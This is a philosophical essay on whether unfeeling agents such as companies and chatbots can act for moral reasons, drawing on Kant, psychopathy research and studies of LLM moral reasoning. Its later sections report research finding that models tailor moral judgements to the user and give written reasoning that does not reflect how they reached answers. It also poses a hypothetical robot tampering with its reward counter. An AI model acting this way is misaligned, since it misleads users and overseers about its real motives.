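Kant gives one feeling, respect for the moral law, a central place in morality, so he is less of an ally than he might seem to those who think morality doesn't depend on feelings. In the *Groundwork*, he says that acting from duty is acting out of this respect. He holds that our own reason produces it, whereas fear and inclination are responses to things that affect us from outside. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he explains that recognising the moral law humbles our self-conceit, which is painful but also leads us to esteem the law.

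Kant's readers disagree about whether the feeling of respect moves us to follow the moral law. Some think that recognising the law's authority moves us, and that respect is how this recognition feels to beings like us. Others think the feeling itself has to move us. On the first reading, a zombie might recognise the law's authority and act on it without the feeling.

A remark in the *Critique* suggests that Kant thought a being could follow the moral law without feeling respect for it. He says that we can't attribute respect to God, who always wills what is right, or to any being without sensibility, because nothing in such a being could get in the way of the law. Respect therefore seems to be something that beings need when their inclinations can conflict with the law. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant says that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead.

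The zombie isn't human, but it isn't like God either, because it can want to stay where it is even when it is standing on someone's foot. If an unfelt desire can tempt it to do wrong, perhaps unfelt respect can restrain it. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), Hess similarly argues that companies can act out of respect for the law without phenomenal consciousness.

### What can people with reduced feelings tell us?

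Psychologists can't compare two people who differ only in whether they feel anything. Whatever reduces a person's feelings is likely to affect other things too, such as what she notices, what she learns and how well she plans. The people they study also still have some feelings, or at least had them while growing up. Studies of human beings can therefore show how much human moral judgement and motivation depend on feelings, or on the brain systems that produce them, but not whether a different kind of agent could make moral judgements and be moved by them without feeling anything.

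Véliz cites psychopaths, who may be intelligent and able to discuss morality but seem to feel no guilt or sympathy. She also mentions evidence that people with a higher tolerance for pain tend to be more callous. If people need moral emotions to appreciate moral reasons, we would expect psychopaths to make very unusual moral judgements. But in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total and found only a small, though statistically significant, relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement.

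Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. A paper excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2022) quotes a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, who found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement. The paper objects that the review covered only moral-dilemma studies that used the traditional approach.

A newer approach, the CNI model, separately estimates people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their general preference for inaction. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study with 443 participants, used the model together with measures of four facets of psychopathy. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms in studies of this kind, while the findings about consequences are mixed. The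 participants were mostly online workers and students, so these findings apply more to differences within the general population than to diagnosed psychopaths.

The kind of harm also seems to matter. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, report three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about hurting them physically. Standing on someone's foot is physical harm. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that psychopaths fail to understand harm because they are insensitive to pain.

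Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people with high levels of psychopathic traits differed from others in what they chose but not in what they judged. This fits Véliz's claim about motivation better than her claim about knowledge. Perhaps some psychopaths know what is wrong but aren't moved by it. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents, or that problems with rational self-control explain their behaviour.

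Philosophers often contrast psychopaths with autistic people. Kennett argued that moral agency doesn't require empathy, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate and make moral judgements. Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. On the account Semler reports, autistic people have low cognitive and high affective empathy, and psychopaths have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy.

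This account of autism is at best a rough generalisation, and the two groups differ in much more than empathy. The contrast also leaves out the possibility of an agent that accurately represents someone's pain and wants it to stop, but doesn't share it. Psychopaths seem to lack both this desire and the shared feeling, so we can't learn from them what the desire would achieve on its own.

Studies of brain damage can measure people's willingness to help more directly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, is important for making decisions. Most earlier studies of damage to it had fewer than ten patients. Some linked the damage to less guilt and generosity, but another found that patients were more willing to cooperate.

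*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 patients with damage to this area, 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 40 people with no brain damage. In each round, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle with 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn two to ten credits. The credits, which were worth money, went to the participant in half of the rounds and to an anonymous person in the other half.

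The three groups did not differ significantly in what they earned for themselves. But the patients with ventromedial damage earned only 73% as much for the other person as the people without brain damage did, and 76% as much as the patients with damage elsewhere. They still did a good deal of work that benefited only someone else. Damage nearer the middle was associated with less helping, while damage further to the side was associated with more helping than in patients with damage elsewhere.

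The task measured choices and grip strength, not what anyone felt about the other person. The damage also made patients less sensitive than people without brain damage to how much effort a choice required. The patients' zombie twins would earn the same amounts on this task, since they would have the same damage and function in the same way. So we can't tell from these results whether the damaged area contributed feelings.

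Other research separates motivation from pleasure. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions. But he says that goals are quite different from desires that involve pleasure or displeasure, and that many philosophers confuse the two. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, but their faces still show the usual signs of liking when they taste sugar. People with addictions may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

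These findings count against the view that we want things only as much as we enjoy them. But people feel their cravings, often intensely, so the findings are compatible with the view that wanting something requires feeling drawn to it.

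## Do companies or present AI systems act for moral reasons in this way?

Unlike the people in these studies, companies and AI systems may never feel anything. If a company or chatbot helps people because helping is right, a real agent may already be doing what Semler's imagined agent does.

### A decision that no director supports

*Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* makes the case for companies. Hess argues that a firm has its own commitments about what is true and what is worth doing. These commitments are found in the firm's policies, incentives and habits, and employees act on them at work whatever their private views. A firm can even acquire a commitment that none of its members holds.

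We can add our own details to Hess's example firm, Acme, using a voting problem made famous by List and Pettit. Suppose Acme cleans metal parts with a solvent. Its rules require it to stop harming its neighbours whenever it has a workable alternative that it can afford. Three directors vote on each point separately, and Acme acts on the results.

| | Does the solvent harm the neighbours? | Would a safer one work? | Can Acme afford it? | Should Acme switch? |
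|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director answers "no" to one of the three questions, so each thinks Acme should keep the old solvent. But every question gets two "yes" votes, so Acme switches. Its reason is that the old solvent is harming people and Acme can afford a safer one that works. None of the directors believes all of that, so if anyone switches for this reason, it is Acme.

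Acme might still follow its rule only to avoid lawsuits. Under Hess's test, a firm did something because morality required it if the firm would have acted differently without that requirement. Acme passes, because it would have kept the solvent if the solvent had been harmless and the directors had known this.

The test is a sensible first check, but it can wrongly fail a company or wrongly pass one. Suppose Acme switched because of the harm, but would have switched anyway because a regulator was about to ban the solvent. Acme fails the test, much like the agent with a backup reason for answering the phone. Suppose instead that Acme switched only because its neighbours were protesting. If the solvent had been harmless, nobody would have protested and Acme would have kept it. Acme therefore passes the test, although it cared only about its image.

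*Corporate Sincerity* proposes a more promising condition. It discusses firms that critics accuse of "reputation washing", and holds that a firm deserves moral credit only if its values, as they function in practice, guide what it does. To apply this to Acme, we would look at how it reached the decision and consider the harm and the protests separately. If Acme would also quietly replace a harmful solvent that nobody outside the firm had noticed, it probably isn't motivated by its image.

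### Does Acme borrow its members' feelings?

Acme's directors and employees are conscious, which may be why the company can respond to moral reasons at all. Hess accepts that a firm may need information and insights that come from empathy, but thinks it can use them without having experiences itself. An employee might visit a family who get headaches from the solvent, feel sorry for them, and write a report that changes the vote, without Acme itself feeling any sympathy.

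The directors might have voted the same way after reading a questionnaire, so Acme doesn't need this employee's sympathy. But directors who read the answers would still know what a headache is like. To remove experience altogether, we would have to imagine a firm staffed by zombies. It would make the same decisions, but people disagree about whether it would make them for moral reasons. Acme is therefore a fairly good example of an agent that acts on a reason without feeling anything itself, but it doesn't show that this can happen when nobody involved feels anything.

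Leffler takes a dimmer view of companies in *Zombies Incorporated*. He calls an agent "standard" if it has the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being, and argues as follows:

1. We owe standard agents an important type of moral concern.
2. We do not owe companies that type of concern.
3. So companies are not standard agents.

Leffler is more confident that we don't owe companies moral concern than he is of any theory that implies we do. Hasnas has pointed out that one such theory might commit us to giving companies the right to vote. Leffler's explanation is that companies have no experiences, so they are "zombie agents", which lack mental states and only mimic agency. He still thinks we have practical reasons to hold them responsible, partly as a bluff, because doing so may help them do better.

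Few people would give Acme a vote, so the argument is quite persuasive. But it shows only that Acme's psychology differs from ours. Perhaps we owe Acme less simply because it can't suffer, which has no bearing on whether it acts for reasons. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly suggest that a future system without consciousness might be a moral agent of a limited kind, although we would owe it no moral concern for its own sake.

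Leffler's explanation that companies only mimic agency goes further than his argument. It follows from their lack of experience only if mental states require experience, which functional theories of belief and desire deny. Most writers on the subject agree with him that companies have no experiences, but he mentions several philosophers who question this, including Eric Schwitzgebel and Stephanie Collins.

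### Planning as acting for a reason

A machine has no conscious members, although conscious people wrote the text it learned from. For Sandis, a robot's programming and the triggers in its surroundings are only reasons *why* it behaves as it does. This leaves open whether the robot takes any consideration to count in favour of what it does.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some systems act for reasons in a minimal sense. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. In an earlier paper, *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin argued that systems trained this way are agents because they exploit the effects of their actions on what they will face next. He did not count systems that learn only to match inputs to correct outputs as agents.

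In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) explains Butlin's argument with the example of Brent, who shakes trees for coconuts. One branch always drops three coconuts, and another always drops five. After enough practice, Brent tends to shake the second because it adds more to his total. On Butlin's view, this makes Brent an agent with a goal, but he could have learned the tendency by habit alone.

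To act for a reason, Brent has to predict what will follow from his actions. Suppose the second branch will snap after one shake, while the first will drop three more coconuts tomorrow. If Brent looks only one step ahead, he takes the five coconuts from the second branch, but if he looks two steps ahead, he sees that the first will give him six in total. Engineers call this "forward search", and call systems that can do it "model-based" because they have a model of how their environment changes. Given Brent's goal, the fact that the second branch will snap counts against shaking it, and he chooses partly in light of that fact.

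This is a thin sense of acting for a reason, but such a system does take in a consideration, connect it with an action, and act differently when the facts change. On Butlin's account, it doesn't need desires or a view about what is good. If we say that it wants coconuts, we say so because we accept a functional theory of desire.

Brent's reasons aren't moral. A robot lifeguard would come closer. Suppose engineers reward it for each swimmer who gets home safely, and it plans rescues by predicting currents and how long each swimmer can stay afloat. It has no concept of rightness, but if its goal is the swimmers' safety, it is like the protective helper who wants the stranger to be safe. We would have to check that this is its goal. If the robot would let people drown whenever it found a way to tamper with the counter that records safe returns, its goal would be a high count rather than the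 swimmers' safety.

### What chatbots learn from ratings

In a thesis finished in January 2025, Semler considers whether ChatGPT, in versions built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, might act for moral reasons in something like Butlin's sense. OpenAI trained a model to predict text from the internet, then trained it to follow instructions. People ranked different replies to the same prompt, for instance putting sexist replies below others, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies would score highly.

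Semler calls this a model-based method, which would mean that Butlin's argument could apply to ChatGPT. But by the definition that Semler takes from Butlin, the standard form of this training is not model-based. The reward model predicts how much people will like a reply, not what will happen if the chatbot gives it. Brent can use his model to predict that a branch will snap, but a chatbot can't use the reward model to predict that a user will follow its advice and get hurt.

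This mistake makes her opponents' case look stronger than it is. On Butlin's view, ChatGPT may be an agent because it learned by reinforcement, but the reward model gives no grounds for saying it acts for reasons. A chatbot could still plan in another way, by writing out what is likely to happen before it answers. If these predictions affect the answer, it does something rather like forward search in words.

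Semler argues that even if ChatGPT acts for reasons, they aren't moral ones. It tracks human judgements, which track what makes an act right only indirectly and imperfectly. If people had ranked sexist replies highly, ChatGPT would produce them. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. That is the wrong kind of reason, and she thinks all of ChatGPT's reasons are of this kind.

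The comparison confuses how an agent acquired a motive with what the motive is now directed at. The man is thinking about the women in the room with him. The people who ranked ChatGPT's replies are not present when it answers users, and in ordinary use there is usually no reward model scoring its replies. A woman whose parents praised her for telling the truth might have grown up a liar if they had praised her for lying. It doesn't follow that she now tells the truth to please her parents, who may be dead. To find out why she tells the truth, we would see what she does when everyone around her would prefer a lie.

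Semler could reply that training on ratings gives a system no incentive to care about anything except approval. If raters approve of a harmful reply, the training rewards it. A system that learned to say whatever raters like would therefore do at least as well as one that learned not to demean anyone, and sometimes better. This worry is serious, but parents also reward what they happen to approve of, and children still often come to care about honesty itself. Children see what lies do to people, and they hear arguments about honesty. Chatbots have at least read many such arguments before anyone rates their replies.

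Some developers now train their systems with written principles as well as ratings. *Governing AI through character*, a study of public documents from the AI company Anthropic, describes training and evaluation that use ranked examples and written "constitutions". It points out that the company's judgements still enter through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. Unlike a rating, though, a principle such as "avoid harm" mentions the harm. Neither principles nor ratings settle what the finished system aims at, so we have to test the system itself.

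### Does it have to question its training?

Semler thinks children differ from chatbots because children eventually learn to reflect critically on the principles they grew up with. She thinks AI systems trained on patterns and ratings can't learn to do this, and so can't recognise moral reasons as moral. Formosa and colleagues compare present systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because others impose the systems' "values" through training and the systems can't critically revise them.

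Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a similar standard, by which an AI system has its own ethics only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they turn out to be inconsistent. A military drone doesn't meet this standard if, during training, it gets better at not killing medics because that earns it more points. Lu thinks that current language models don't meet it either, but that a system without consciousness might one day.

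Lu's comparison with board games suggests that learning from rewards needn't rule this out. Observers attributed the success of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, to its enormous searches and the rules that people had given it for judging positions. AlphaGo and its successors also learned by playing. Although they were rewarded only for winning, they learned well beyond what people had taught them, including strategies for Go that professionals now study.

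These standards are reasonable for autonomy but too high for acting for a moral reason. The eight-year-old who hands in a wallet may be years away from being able to question how her parents raised her. Someone who never questions an oppressive upbringing can still pull a stranger out of the road because the stranger is in danger. If a chatbot can't revise its principles, its values may not be fully its own, but they could still include someone else's safety.

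### Tests that vary what matters

Most tests of language models don't show which reason an answer depends on. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations mostly check whether models agree with human judgements. An agent that gave the right answers out of self-interest, like Kant's prudent shopkeeper, would do very well on such a test.

Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their warning about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author works, reports that the team wanted to "pump the brakes" on talk of moral expertise in AI.

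A better test is to change one feature at a time and check whether the answer changes. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave models from several families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, stories about a self-driving car that has to choose whom to spare. The stories varied in nine features, including how many people were on each side, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were fit or obese. The experiment measured each feature's average effect on a model's choices.

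This design can separate good reasons from bad ones. The number of people who will die is plausibly a moral reason, and whether they are obese isn't. But the study compared the models with human preferences, and people can prefer the wrong things. A model that favoured fit pedestrians as much as people do would score well on that comparison, even though it would be responding to a bad reason.

One can also add a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the model's choice changes. If it does, something other than the moral features is influencing the choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) put an unrelated event before each of 687 fairly clear moral scenarios and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

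The morally irrelevant feature that bears most on Semler's claim about approval is who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and found that the user's identity affects how wrong they rate an act to be. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to whoever seems to be asking. We would expect this if a model were like the man who keeps his sexist joke to himself in the wrong company.

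It is evidence for Semler's view, but it comes from small models that don't reason before they answer. An irrelevant influence also needn't be the only one. A judge who gives harsher sentences when she has slept badly may still have convicted a burglar because the evidence was strong. To show that a model responds *only* to approval, one would have to vary the harm while keeping approval the same, and find that the model's response doesn't change.

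### Can they find the considerations that matter?

An agent can't act on a moral consideration it doesn't notice. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) therefore tested several skills separately, including identifying the morally important features of a story, weighing them, and connecting them with reasons. It compared models with members of the public, and used new stories as well as published ones, which models might have seen in training. *MOREBENCH* (2025) similarly assesses the reasoning as well as the verdict, giving credit for mentioning the key considerations and for leaving out irrelevant ones.

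*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence that language models reason badly about morality. It re-examines 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should cover. Models that wrote their own marking schemes came up with at least 2.26 times as many distinct and morally relevant considerations. The paper attributes the earlier low scores to open-ended questions, which don't bring out everything a model can say. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

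These results make it hard to maintain that language models fail to identify the considerations that matter. But a model can list those considerations without being motivated by them, just as a barrister can list every reason for acquitting her client even if none of them is why she defends him.

For Semler, someone who is sensitive to moral considerations notices them while doing something else, which the lists can't show. If a user asks a chatbot for code that would break into a website, the chatbot should notice the problem even though nobody asked it a moral question. She accepts that ChatGPT sometimes did this, by refusing harmful requests, but doubts that it responded to these considerations because they were morally important. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, avoids people for the same reason it avoids table legs, not because people matter morally.

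### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Chatbots usually give reasons for their moral answers, and the reasons are often impressive. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 responses to six moral dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. One dilemma was whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers used other language models to sort the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to reasoning from universal principles.

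The sorting models placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages. About 20% of human responses typically fall there, and about half of human responses fall in stage 4, where people appeal to rules and social order. The tested model's size made a small difference, and telling it to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the tested models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development behind it.

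That conclusion doesn't establish that the models have no moral reasons, because how people acquire moral concepts doesn't settle what it takes to have them. The models' consistency is also weak evidence. Their average stage varied only from 5.28 on a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, which the paper treats as a sign that they weren't responding to the problems at all. But two answers at stage 5 can appeal to different considerations, and a person who always reasoned from principles would get similarly consistent scores.

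A further analysis bears more directly on motives, because it compares the models' stated reasons with their choices. The two were fairly well correlated (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, and the big reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B had the smallest. Such a gap is weak evidence that a stated reason is false, though, because Kohlberg sorted people by how they justified a choice, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug.

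Kasat and colleagues also cite more direct evidence, though it isn't specifically about morality. Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote out reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined three models' written reasoning on 1,200 moral scenarios, each presented in three ways. It looked for places where a model checked its conclusion against the facts or reconsidered its first thought. Deliberating made the models' verdicts only a little more stable.

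So we shouldn't trust a chatbot's explanation of why it gave a moral answer. But a false explanation doesn't show that the real reason wasn't moral. Huckleberry Finn can't explain why he protects Jim, and would probably give a bad explanation if pressed. Whether he acts for a moral reason depends on what moves him, and researchers can look directly for what moves a machine.

### Looking inside

In *BACH-V* (2026), researchers trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to pick out particular values. A probe for a given value responded more strongly to text about that value than to text about others, whether the model was discussing the value in the abstract, interpreting a concrete event, or making a decision.

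A detector might pick up something that has no influence on the model's behaviour, so the researchers also altered the activity, a technique called steering. Steering changed how the model interpreted concrete events and what it decided, but had little effect on how it understood the values in the abstract. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also uses steering, to test whether internal directions that correspond to moral concerns have causal effects.

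Hess's test for companies doesn't provide this kind of evidence. If Acme has a backup motive, asking what it would otherwise have done won't reveal which motive it acted on. With a language model, researchers can change a representation and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the model's self-reports. The results count against the idea that a model only adds moral words after something else has determined its answer.

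They don't yet show that the values are the model's own. A con man's decisions also depend on how he represents his victim's values, and he would change his story if he came to believe that she cared more about loyalty than money. To tell the difference, an experimenter could look for separate representations of the harm to a third person and of the user's approval, and then change one while leaving the other alone. If the model kept refusing to help with a fraud when it represented the user as delighted by the fraud, but stopped refusing when it no longer represented a victim, it would look much more like the protective helper than the con man.

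### What about the systems we have now?

Semler argued in 2025 that AI systems were not moral agents, partly because they weren't agents of any kind. She argued that they had no mental states, whether we think of beliefs as representations or as the best interpretation of behaviour. Some of her other reasons depended on what AI systems could do at the time. She cited evidence from 2023 that language models struggled to use tools such as calculators, which they now use routinely. She also thought that an agent must keep learning after its release, whereas the models of the time kept the same internal settings and forgot everything between conversations. But some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories and still act for reasons, such as making tea because they want it.

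Her point about instability has held up better. The models she discussed gave different answers to slightly different versions of the same question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that more recent models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, and it counts their failures as evidence against robust moral competence. If a model will argue as a utilitarian in one conversation and as a Kantian in the next, it is hard to say what the model itself wants. But it may still have values of its own that show only in what it refuses to argue, as an actor's values might show only in the parts he refuses to play.

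Present AI systems probably respond to some morally relevant features, and these sometimes affect what they do. It is still an open question whether they respond *for the sake of* anyone's safety, or of doing right. Semler herself saw no barrier in principle to a future system being a moral agent.

Even a clear case of a present AI system acting for moral reasons would not settle whether a nonconscious agent can do so, because people disagree about whether AI systems are or could be conscious. If a system clearly rescued strangers because it was right, someone who thinks only conscious beings can act for moral reasons could take the rescue as evidence that the system is conscious.
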